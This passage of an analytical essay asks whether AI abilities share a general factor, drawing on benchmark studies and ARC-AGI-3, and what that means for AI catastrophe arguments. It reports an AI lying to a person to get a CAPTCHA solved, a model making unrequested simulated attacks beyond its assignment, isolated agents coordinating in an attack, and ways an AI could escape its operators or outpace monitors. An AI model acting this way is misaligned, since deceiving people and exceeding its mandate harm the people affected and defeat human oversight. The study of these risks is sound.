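(3 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) / 3 = 2

because there are three variances and three pairs, each counted twice. This sum, the first principal component, accounts for 2 of the 3 units, or 67%. With unrelated tests it would account for 33%. Factor analysis, a close relative of this method, sets aside whatever a test doesn't share with the others, and in this example it would give 50%.

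For k tests that all correlate at r, the first component's share is

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.4, a general factor, g, explains 46% of the differences between people's scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual share for people at 40 to 60%. He also cites a finding that the general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, so g doesn't depend on one particular set. But 46% leaves more than half of the differences unexplained, and an excellent mathematician may still have a very poor sense of direction.

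Comparing shares from different studies is risky because using fewer tests makes the factor look bigger. With the same correlation of 0.4, the formula gives 55% for four tests and 42% for forty.

### Why the factor need not be one mechanism

Krakauer separates two ideas called g. Psychometric g is the statistical pattern, and the evidence for it is very strong. Psychological g is a single cause behind the pattern, such as faster nerve signals or one particular brain network, and psychologists have argued about it for a century.

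In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern could arise without such a cause. If a mind has 1,000 small, independent components and each test draws on 600 of them at random, any two tests will share about 360. Their scores will then correlate at about 360/600 = 0.6, even though no component is general.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, which they called mutualism. In their model, abilities start out separate and help one another grow, as when reading teaches a child new words and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. Each ability has its own limit, K, which varies from person to person. In a simplified version with two abilities, growth stops when

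x₁ = K₁ + c·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + c·x₁

where c is the strength of the help. Solving the two equations gives x₁ = (K₁ + cK₂)/(1 − c²), and the same for x₂ with the limits swapped. Each final ability now depends on both limits. If the limits vary equally and are unrelated across people, the final abilities correlate at

2c / (1 + c²)

With c at only 0.2, the correlation is 0.38, close to what human tests typically show. Rogier Kievit and colleagues found some direct support for this in 2017, when they tested young people twice. Those who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary.

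All of these explanations predict that scores on different tests will be positively correlated, so researchers can't use the correlations alone to determine which is right. They have to track abilities as they develop, or change one and see whether the others change too.

Some animals also show a general factor. In a 2003 study, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, and one factor accounted for 38% of the variance. The evidence from chimpanzees is mixed. Esther Herrmann's group found a factor for spatial tasks but no general one in 2010, while William Hopkins and colleagues reported a general factor in 2014, using much the same tasks. Each of these studies compared members of a single species, so the factors they found don't provide a way to rank a mouse and a person on the same scale.

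### One factor or three in language models

To do the same for AI, researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) as a test. The early studies disagreed about the number of factors. Ryan Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), compared 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), studied 591 models on 12 tests and found one dominant factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance, though the data fitted well only after they added a smaller factor for knowledge, reading and writing.

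These results conflict less than they seem to. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Burnell's comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, so there could be a general factor above all three. The standard theory of human intelligence has the same structure, with g above the broad abilities. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades finding a set of tests that covers most of human intelligence, and AI may need a different set.

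Ilić and Gignac preferred to call their factor "achievement" rather than "intelligence", because the scores seemed to reflect what the models had learned more than how well they reasoned about anything new.

Later studies also found that the first component accounted for most of the variance in benchmark scores. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) put its share at about 80% among public models. Within each family of models, performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) report that the first component accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

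The highest figure comes from Krakauer, who collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For the 19 models with results on all of five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. After he removed that component, scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (science) were still positively correlated, as were scores on school arithmetic and coding, but most other pairs became negatively correlated. He takes this as evidence that specialised abilities trade off against one another beneath the general factor.

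Much of that result comes from the method itself. Removing the first component from k equally correlated tests always leaves correlations of −1/(k − 1) between them. For five tests that is −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. Negative correlations like these would appear even if the models had no trade-offs, so only the pairs of tests that stayed positively correlated are very informative, and with 19 models they are limited evidence.

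### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. Its main use is to compare models that never took the same test, since developers stop using old benchmarks once every new model gets nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which places the capability of models and the difficulty of tests on one scale. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

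score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose a is 1 for both an old test and a new one. Model A gets 50% on the old test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, which we can set at 0. Model B gets 88% on the old test, so its capability is 2. It gets 27% on the new test, so that test's difficulty is 3. Model C gets 73% on the new test, so its capability is 4. A and C have no test in common, but we can place them on the same scale because B took both tests.

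This method assumes a single scale, so it can't prove that one exists. But it could fail badly if the assumption were wrong, and for models it doesn't. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and a mathematics test and a coding test correlate nearly as strongly as two tests of the same kind.

This scale fits people much less well than it fits models. GPQA reported in 2023 that skilled people from outside the field scored 34% on its postgraduate science questions, even with web access, when guessing would score 25%. Language models soon did far better, but for years the same models failed at visual puzzles that most adults can solve. One score for models and one for people can't account for both results. The index works for models partly because they resemble one another more than they resemble people.

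In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of the index's data accounts for about half of the variance. This is less than Krakauer's 90%, but it covers far more tests. With dozens of tests, the first component's share of the variance is nearly the same as the average correlation between tests, so half the variance means correlations of around 0.5, not far from the human figure. Epoch also filled each of the many gaps in the data using the five most similar models, which probably makes the models look more alike than they are.

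A second component was on the edge of statistical significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at working through tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised this as a description of Anthropic's model, Claude. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest-scoring all came from OpenAI.

### Why everything can improve at once

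Epoch AI warns that benchmarks used over a long period will correlate because newer models tend to score higher across them. Similarly, children with bigger feet spell better in a primary school because they are older and have had more lessons. Among children of the same age, the correlation mostly disappears.

Krakauer tried to correct for it. Release date alone explained 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K, the test of school arithmetic, and 72% on GPQA Diamond. If the two tests had nothing in common except progress over time, they would still correlate at

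√(0.47 × 0.72) ≈ 0.58

When he compared each model's scores with those its release date predicted, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so time is only part of the explanation. Models released in the same month still differ in size and budget, and a developer who spends more on training usually gets better results on most tests. Models also learn from much the same internet text, and their developers know which benchmarks customers look at. Apart from coaching for exams, that last influence has no close equivalent in the human general factor.

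Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve each one because customers want them all. The difference matters for any forecast about superintelligence, because in the contingent world a model could become superhuman at mathematics without improving at anything else.

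The Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic focused on coding and computer tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Those models are from 2024 and 2025, so the pattern may not hold for newer ones.

Epoch suggests testing models on unusual tasks that are unlikely to be in their training data. If a deep general ability underlies the scores, the models with the best general scores should also do best on these tasks. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks count as unusual.

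### GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten abilities

A first component describes how scores vary between models, but it doesn't show how uneven any one model's abilities are. If every model had the same weakness, that weakness would not affect the correlations, so researchers would need a standard from outside the group of models to find it.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measure AI against a well-educated adult. They test ten broad abilities from the standard theory of human intelligence, using tasks modelled on those psychologists give to people, and award up to ten points for each ability. A total of 100 would mean AGI.

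| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled, but the ten scores became slightly less even. Their standard deviation rose from 2.7 points to 3.1 because three abilities didn't improve while mathematics gained six points and reasoning seven. The score for storing memories is zero because the weights of deployed models are fixed. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a very long context window as a workaround for this weakness rather than a cure.

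The scores understate how uneven the abilities are because they stop at ten points. GPT-5 gets 9 for general knowledge, the same as a person who knows nearly everything an educated adult knows, although GPT-5 can answer questions in far more fields than any person. The ten-point limit suits a test for AGI, but a test for superintelligence would need to measure how far a model exceeds it.

People and models with equal total scores can also find different parts of the same task hard. Haznitrama and colleagues gave both a game in which players open boxes to find hidden tokens while avoiding boxes they have already ruled out. People found it hard to remember their earlier moves, and scored 0.98 out of 1 when they could see a record of them. The models always had this record. When the boxes appeared only as a picture, several models scored close to zero on the hard version. GPT-5 scored 0.63 with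 the picture alone and 0.99 when the researchers added a description in words, which contained nothing that wasn't in the picture. Only 11 people took part, and the models are from 2025, but the contrast is too large for a few unusual players to explain.

### A test based on compression

Hendrycks and colleagues look for human abilities, so they could miss abilities that people lack. Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues tried to avoid this with a test called SuperARC, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. Models must find the rule behind a sequence and continue it. The test is based on the idea that understanding something lets someone describe it briefly. For example, a short program ("write 01 five hundred times") can produce a thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1, while a program that lists all thousand digits doesn't use the pattern.

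In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil defines superintelligence as a system that is flawless at abstraction and at predicting whatever can be predicted. No person meets that definition. He left out social intelligence, which he thinks people may be better at than logic, because he wanted to measure what is most useful in science.

Newer versions of some models did worse than older ones, which Zenil attributes to developers training them for human-centred tests. If that holds up, it is evidence against the deep world, in which a model that improves on dozens of benchmarks should also improve on this test. The test uses sequences of abstract digits, which makes it roughly the kind of unusual test Epoch had in mind.

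The size of the gap is harder to interpret. *Ingest*, a set of online notes on an earlier preprint, gives scores of 0.007 to 0.042 for language models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5, and a perfect 1.000 for a hybrid system. But the hybrid used methods from the same mathematical theory as the test, so its perfect score is unsurprising. Most of the models' correct programs simply printed the sequence. A model would also score badly if it could write a good program but printed the digits because nobody insisted on a short answer. These models are also old by now, and Zenil said recent systems often combine a language model with symbolic tools. He told Nautilus that he had moved closer to the view that pattern matching and more data can produce general intelligence.

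### Success half the time and four times in five

A model can be uneven over repeated attempts as well as across abilities. METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, and the length it can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated these at 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had been 2 hours 42 minutes and 32 minutes, so on these estimates, which model was ahead depended on the success rate required.

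Longer tasks offer more chances to fail, so some gap is inevitable. In 2025 Toby Ord suggested a simple model in which an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. If h is the length at which it succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

2^(−t/h)

This reaches 80% when t is 0.32h. For Opus 4.5, that would be 93 minutes, more than three times the 27 that METR found.

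Uneven ability across kinds of task could explain the difference. Suppose a model lacks a skill needed for 15% of the tasks and fails those however short they are, while the rest follow Ord's rule. The task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time is then nearly nine times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, instead of about three times. More care on each step would help such a model little, because it would still lack the skill. For Opus 4.5 the ratio was about 11, but that estimate has a wide margin of error. METR's range for the 50% length ran from under two hours to more than twenty, and most of its tasks involve software.

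A model's score can vary even when the task stays the same. Haznitrama and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, three times on the same picture version of the box game. Its average score was 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so a single run could have made it look either good or bad at the game.

### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

The best recent test of whether gaps in ability last is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games released in March (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The games come without instructions, so a player has to experiment to work out the goal and then reach it. The score depends on how many actions this takes. People can solve every game, but the best AI model scored 0.50% at launch. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had raised the best score to 62.7%, or 99.9% under different conditions.

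The human figure of 100% is for people as a group. The organisation behind the test recruited about 500 members of the public without selecting for puzzle skill. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that the standard for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so players who gave up don't affect the standard.

Early on, developers could raise a score by writing software for a particular game, but the gains didn't carry over to other games. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with hand-made software and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system that reached 100% on the public games in July, but developers can study those games as long as they like. The September results are from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

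The two September scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes information between the model and the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had argued for such features in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's own. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% with the official harness.

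Astra's results at different settings suggest that memory was most of the remaining problem. On the Standard harness, where Astra kept only its written notes from one move to the next, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. On the Provider Adapter harness, with the same games and weights, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with extended reasoning turned off.

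Which score is fairer depends on the comparison. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like test between companies and thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* object that Astra's records depended on heavily optimised prompts. But people in the test kept their memories between moves, so the 99.9% score was arguably achieved under conditions closer to theirs. If changing the surrounding software supplies a missing memory, its absence doesn't seem to be a deep difference between minds.

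Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even an AI that solved the games would need many more actions than people did. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Its notes described each game in a compact notation it had invented, with symbols for the objects and the order of planned moves. That looks much more like working out the rules than trying every possible action.

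People still cost much less than Astra. Astra's best runs cost about $26,000 on the Standard harness and about $19,000 on the other, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

### Whether the gaps are levelling out

ARC-AGI-3 scores from March and September show that a very large gap can mostly close in six months. By September, language models could learn an unfamiliar task by experiment, so the March score wasn't proof that they couldn't. The games were unseen, so memorised answers can't explain all of the improvement.

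Astra's results on the ARC Prize games don't show that its other abilities have caught up. ARC Prize says that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and that a near-perfect score doesn't prove AGI. The results also don't show why Astra improved. If OpenAI trained it on many similar puzzle games, the gain may be narrow. If the gain came from general training, other abilities probably improved too. Testing Astra on tasks that resemble the games only in having no instructions would be a good way to find out.

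The choice of benchmarks also distorts how uneven models' abilities look. Epoch AI suspects that tests get the most attention when the best models do poorly on them. Suppose a model has a hundred abilities, ten of them weak. Researchers publish tests of those ten, and developers fix them within a year, but by then researchers have found ten more, so the number of weak abilities stays the same. Someone who follows the old tests will see the gaps disappear, while someone who follows the new ones will see no change.

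A fixed, broad set of tests would avoid this, and the ten abilities measured by Hendrycks and colleagues come closest. GPT-5 scored higher on them than GPT-4, but its profile was no more even. That comparison covers only two models, and the newer one was released in August 2025. Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that reasoning about new problems has improved a great deal since then. They are weak evidence about long-term memory storage, because condensing the history of one game is a much smaller achievement than learning a job over several months.

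Krakauer thinks models are becoming less alike in their strengths. On four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80% for the next group and 64% for the latest. But the last group has only four models, as he acknowledges, and four models with random scores on four tests would give around 60%. Some of the fall may also come from the tests, because when nearly every model gets more than 90% on a benchmark, the remaining differences are largely chance, and chance differences on one test don't correlate with those on another. The share could therefore fall even if the models' abilities were becoming more alike.

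## What the answer changes in arguments about catastrophe

Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe often begin with a superintelligence that outdoes people at virtually everything. If future systems stay as uneven in their abilities as today's, such a system may never appear. Most of the arguments would still apply, because each step depends on only a few particular abilities.

### What each step needs

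*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), an online essay, sets out Bostrom's argument as premises. People will probably build a superintelligence within decades or centuries. It will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning nobody on Earth could stop it from doing as it pleased. It would then take control of most of the resources within its reach and probably use them in ways that conflict with human values.

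The essay objects that the argument uses "intelligence" in three different senses: the ability to do most of the cognitive tasks people do, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. A single quantity that feeds its own growth fits the account of rapid self-improvement, but a machine with a lot of it might still be unable to hack computers or manipulate people. A machine with the full range of human abilities could do both, but the essay argues that a mind able to reflect on ethics and literature would be unlikely to go on filling the universe with paperclips, the stock example of a pointless goal. It concludes that no single meaning makes every step of the argument plausible.

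That is a fair criticism of an argument that uses one word throughout. We can repair the argument by naming what each step needs.

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up its own improvement | Skill at AI research |
| AI gains the upper hand over people | Superiority in the abilities that decide the conflict, and access to the means |
| AI uses its advantage against people's interests | Goals or habits that its developers did not intend |
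| People fail to stop it in time | Speed, concealment or work that people cannot check |

Nothing in the right-hand column requires a common scale or a new kind of mind. But a superintelligence is by definition one system with all the necessary abilities, so anyone who drops the word has to argue that one system, or several working together, would have them.

The essay's point about reflection bears on the third step. A commenter replied that people with a deep grasp of literature and moral philosophy have still wanted terrible things, so reflection doesn't guarantee good aims even in people. If machines work differently from us, human examples are a poor guide to their aims. A machine might never develop an obsession with paperclips, but it might also lack whatever makes most people recoil from cruelty.

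### Self-improvement with several abilities

In a 1965 passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity would design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This inference depends only on the machine's ability to design machines, so a system that was brilliant at AI research but hopeless at poetry, cooking and chess could start the same process.

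*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that exponential growth requires a single variable whose rate of increase depends on its current level. A commenter answered that an AI could improve on several variables at once, and a small model bears this out. Suppose AI research depends on two skills, programming (c) and choosing experiments (d), and each helps the other to grow:

rate of change of c = d

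rate of change of d = c

If both start at 1, both grow exponentially and reach about 148 after five units of time, even though they are never combined into one number.

Such growth can easily fail in the same model. If research also needs a third skill that stays at 1, and the weakest of the three limits the rate of progress, c and d reach only 6 after five units of time. The essay is more convincing when it says that the various abilities would have to improve in the right balance. The dispute about an intelligence explosion is therefore mostly about bottlenecks, such as a skill that lags behind, a shortage of chips or experiments that take months. Treating intelligence as a single scale hides these bottlenecks, but rejecting that picture doesn't show that they exist.

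A sceptical article in the online magazine Persuasion argues that self-improvement cannot run away because nearly every real process settles into an equilibrium. Growth surely ends somewhere, but that is little comfort until we know where. An epidemic also levels off, sometimes only after most people have caught the disease.

### Which abilities decide a conflict

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) reports that snakes bite about five million people a year and kill about a hundred thousand of them. In these encounters, the snake's venom and quick reflexes matter more than the person's greater intelligence.

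Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, distinguishes a "central system", which does the thinking, from the "peripheral systems" through which it acts, such as weapons, laboratories, computer networks and speech. A superintelligence with no connection to the world could not harm anyone. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he commanded a security apparatus that killed about a million people in two years. The same brain could not have done this in Switzerland, without such an apparatus.

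An AI might therefore escape its operators if it were better than them at breaking into computers, copying itself and avoiding detection, even if it were worse at nursing or plumbing. A longer conflict would draw on more abilities. The escaped system would need money, electricity and working hardware, and it would have to obtain them itself or get people to help. Sotos also points out that some plans need physical things that take time to make, however clever the planner is, and that this delay would give people a chance to respond.

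He goes further and doubts that a superintelligence would add much to the dangers people already pose. Suppose N people are each able to end civilisation, and each has a chance P of doing so in any year. The time by which civilisation has an even chance of having ended is

median lifetime = ln 0.5 / (N × ln(1 − P))

With 3,000 such people and a one-in-a-million chance for each, the answer is 231 years. Adding a machine as dangerous as one of these people shortens it by only 28 days.

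The reassuring result comes from treating the machine as one more person. Sotos also considers a machine with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, as dangerous as about 50,000 of these people. His formula then gives civilisation a median lifetime of about 13 years. He replies that a world with 50,000 such people is nearer and more probable than murderous software. That may be true, but it is a separate forecast that the formula doesn't support.

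### Savant systems

The philosopher Susan Schneider calls AI systems "savant systems" if they combine abilities far above the human level with serious deficits. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, whose notion of strange intelligence builds on hers, note that many autistic people dislike the associations of the word "savant".) Sotos uses "savant" for software that excels in only one or a few areas, such as a calculator. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, uses it for broader systems. She counts chatbots as general intelligences because they work across many subjects, although they invent facts and tend to agree with whoever is using them.

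Schneider contrasts them with "strict AGI", a machine whose behaviour on cognitive tasks would be indistinguishable from a normal person's. On what she calls the Standard View, strict AGI comes first, superintelligence soon follows, and people may get only one chance to control it. She shares the worry about control but thinks strict AGI may never happen. Chatbots already write a ten-page paper in seconds, and to produce a strict AGI, developers would have to make them worse at such tasks, which they have no reason to do. If people wait for strict AGI before taking precautions, they could miss a dangerous system that doesn't resemble a person.

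Reports on AI and cybersecurity in 2026 fit this warning. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported that the model completed an unrequested simulated attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results come from a simulation, and the version with safeguards may behave differently. But OpenAI agents had already attacked a real company, Hugging Face, in July.

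OpenAI's systems were much less impressive at other work. Help Net Security reported in September that a person had needed to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. A company that watched only for humanlike performance at all kinds of work might have seen nothing urgent. OpenAI saw the danger because its framework has a separate threshold for cyber capability, so some developers already follow part of Schneider's advice.

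Deficits also matter less if a system can get help. Schneider cites a case in which GPT-4 hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites, and told the person that it was visually impaired. She also worries that AI services from different companies could interact and form "megasystems" that nobody designed and that current safety methods can't handle. This is speculative, but tests of one model at a time would probably miss them. According to METR's August investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

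### Power and people with tools

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against treating superintelligence as a special danger. They think the word "intelligence" has confused the debate and that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. In their view, people have gained power mainly through technology. We can change the climate, which our distant ancestors couldn't do, even though our bodies and brains differ little from theirs.

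*AI as Normal Technology* therefore argues that the right comparison for a future AI is a person who also has AI, and that AI would not be more intelligent in any useful sense than people acting with its help. Chess is an exception, because a player who consults a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it recommends. Narayanan's slides of the same title explain why he expects few such exceptions. In chess, people are limited by how much they can compute. In writing, the limits are intrinsic to the task, and in medical research they come from missing knowledge, so faster thinking helps less.

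Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they deny that capable systems must gain dangerous amounts of power. They want to prevent this with methods engineers already use, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, making its actions reversible and installing automatic cut-outs. They also argue that a system has to perform well on minor jobs before anyone trusts it with major ones. If a robot broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster, its operators would switch it off long before they let it run a factory. They regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes a disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, as a speculative risk. Their analysis leaves out military AI.

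In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) separates the two for a different reason. He argues that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many domains would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He adds that physicists don't run the world, and that political leaders are powerful because millions of people accept their authority. He expects automated companies to outcompete human ones in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. One commenter answered that an AI could run as thousands of nearly identical copies with shared goals, which would give it the cooperation that a lone genius lacks.

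*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very fast progress. It borrows a joke from a 2017 paper that used the standard objections to superintelligence to prove that no machine could be larger than a person. A jumbo jet is plainly larger than a man, even though size has many dimensions and it is hard to say whether a very long, thin snake is larger. This answers the claim that intelligence can't be compared between species, but not the claim about power, since a machine could be far more intelligent than people and still have no access to anything important.

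The comparison with people who have tools counts the AI as part of the human side, which is reasonable for a calculator. But arguments about loss of control concern an AI that doesn't serve its users' interests, and the abilities of such an AI can't be added to theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore use the comparison only if their account of control works.

The speed of automated attacks challenges that account. Suppose an attack takes 200 steps at one second each, and a person spends 30 seconds approving each step of the defence. The attack is over in a little more than three minutes, while approving a 200-step defence takes 100 minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that having a person approve every action is usually impractical, and they recommend automated safeguards with people in overall charge. Those safeguards may themselves be AI systems, in which case the defence also depends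 on how reliable those systems are.

The AI Futures Project grants that ordinary security may be enough for systems near the human level. It compares the problem of securing stronger systems to that of an intelligence agency, which has good locks and passwords but also checks whether its employees work for the enemy. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI as an engineering problem and note that defenders can inspect a system's internals. That advantage is limited at present because researchers can trace only some of what a model does.

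### Are people already near the limit?

To support their view, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think that chance limits performance on such tasks and that people are already close to the limit.

In forecasting, better judgment can make little difference if the evidence stays the same. Suppose each of many events has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70% every time has an average squared error of 0.21, and one who says 60% has 0.22. But the lowest possible error depends on what the forecaster knows. If better information shows that half of the events have a 90% chance and the other half 50%, it falls to 0.17. A machine that could read and combine more evidence might therefore forecast better than people, even if neither could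 do better with the evidence people use now.

The AI Futures Project adds that observers have put the limit of human forecasting too low before. In 1980, an observer would have thought professional pundits were the limit. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later found ordinary people who forecast better, and teams with statistical tools did better still. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the site LessWrong, describes both predictions as already falsified or soon to be. That looks partly right for persuasion. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But this result doesn't show that AI can talk people into harming themselves, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out about an earlier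 study.

The economist Noah Smith considers a more general version of the argument in a 2026 post on his newsletter, Noahpinion. He thinks machines are now smarter than people in most ways that matter, and he is struck by how little daily life has changed. One explanation is that laws, institutions and other frictions slow change. Another is that intelligence has diminishing returns. Smith quotes Chollet, who equates intelligence with efficient learning and thinks its efficiency has a limit. On this view, improving intelligence is like "making the ball rounder", which leaves little room for improvement once the ball is nearly round.

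Smith gives the example of the mathematician Terence Tao, who is superhuman to talk to about mathematics but only sensible about where to have lunch, a choice that perhaps nobody could make much better. Smith also quotes Clifford Sosin, who thinks reasoning can fill the gaps between known facts but can't produce new facts. Sosin expects machines to be close to godlike in fields such as coding and mathematics, where the gaps are smooth and answers are easy to check. But most of the world consists of complex systems in which small errors grow, and there he expects cleverness to reach its limits quickly.

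If Sosin is right, a superintelligence would be worse at running an economy or predicting a war than many people fear. But breaking into computers is largely coding, and an attacker usually learns at once whether an attempt worked. His argument therefore implies that a superintelligence would be highly capable in one of the fields that most worry safety researchers.

Small advantages can also decide a conflict if they are repeated often enough. A gambler who wins 51% of even-money bets has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000 bets. Gains in judgment can therefore still be dangerous even when diminishing returns make each one smaller.

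The argument also doesn't place the limit for machines at the human level. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off there, at least if we consider groups of AI systems, and suggest that diminishing returns or limits on computing power will determine how far it gets. Smith himself expects large gains in productivity even if no single AI is ever much wiser than a thoughtful person, because companies can build more data centres and run more copies, while the supply of people depends on birth rates. The ability to run more copies would also matter in a conflict.

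### Testing without a common scale

If abilities don't rise and fall together, we can learn little about the rest by testing one. A bizarre mistake may reveal only a blind spot, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that a high IQ score doesn't show that a system is generally strong. IQ scores may go along with other abilities in people, but the same may not be true of AI systems.

The same reasoning undermines any plan to tighten the rules once AI reaches "human level". A system could become dangerously good at hacking and at persuasion at quite different times, so each ability needs its own test and threshold. This follows from the lack of a common scale, and it would hold even if machines worked just as brains do, because people's talents also vary.

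Testers also have to decide what to connect the model to. If Sotos is right, the same model can be harmless on an isolated computer and dangerous with access to a laboratory. The ARC-AGI-3 results also showed how much a score can depend on the surrounding software. A test of the bare model may therefore greatly understate what someone else could do with it.

### Errors that people do not expect

A mind that works differently from ours is harder to test. A driving examiner can pass a learner after less than an hour because the examiner knows how human drivers tend to fail. Someone who handles rain, roundabouts and pedestrians competently is very unlikely to mistake a painted wall for a road. Experience with human drivers gives no such assurance about a machine that sees by other means, so testers have to check many things they would take for granted in a person.

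Even many tests may not be enough. If a system has a 1% chance of a serious failure on each task, it still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without one. Those 300 tasks also give little evidence about kinds of tasks that nobody thought to include. Testers can look for such gaps by searching for inputs that cause failure, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even the most capable systems to fail some seemingly obvious tasks. A list of such failures helps people decide where to use a system, but it is a poor measure of how capable the system is.

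### Work that people cannot check

A wider reach makes oversight harder, since people may be unable to judge work they could not have done. Mathematicians can use software to check a proof they don't understand, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend similar formal checks for important computer code. Such checks require an exact statement of what counts as correct, which nobody has for an economic policy or a plan to reorganise a hospital.

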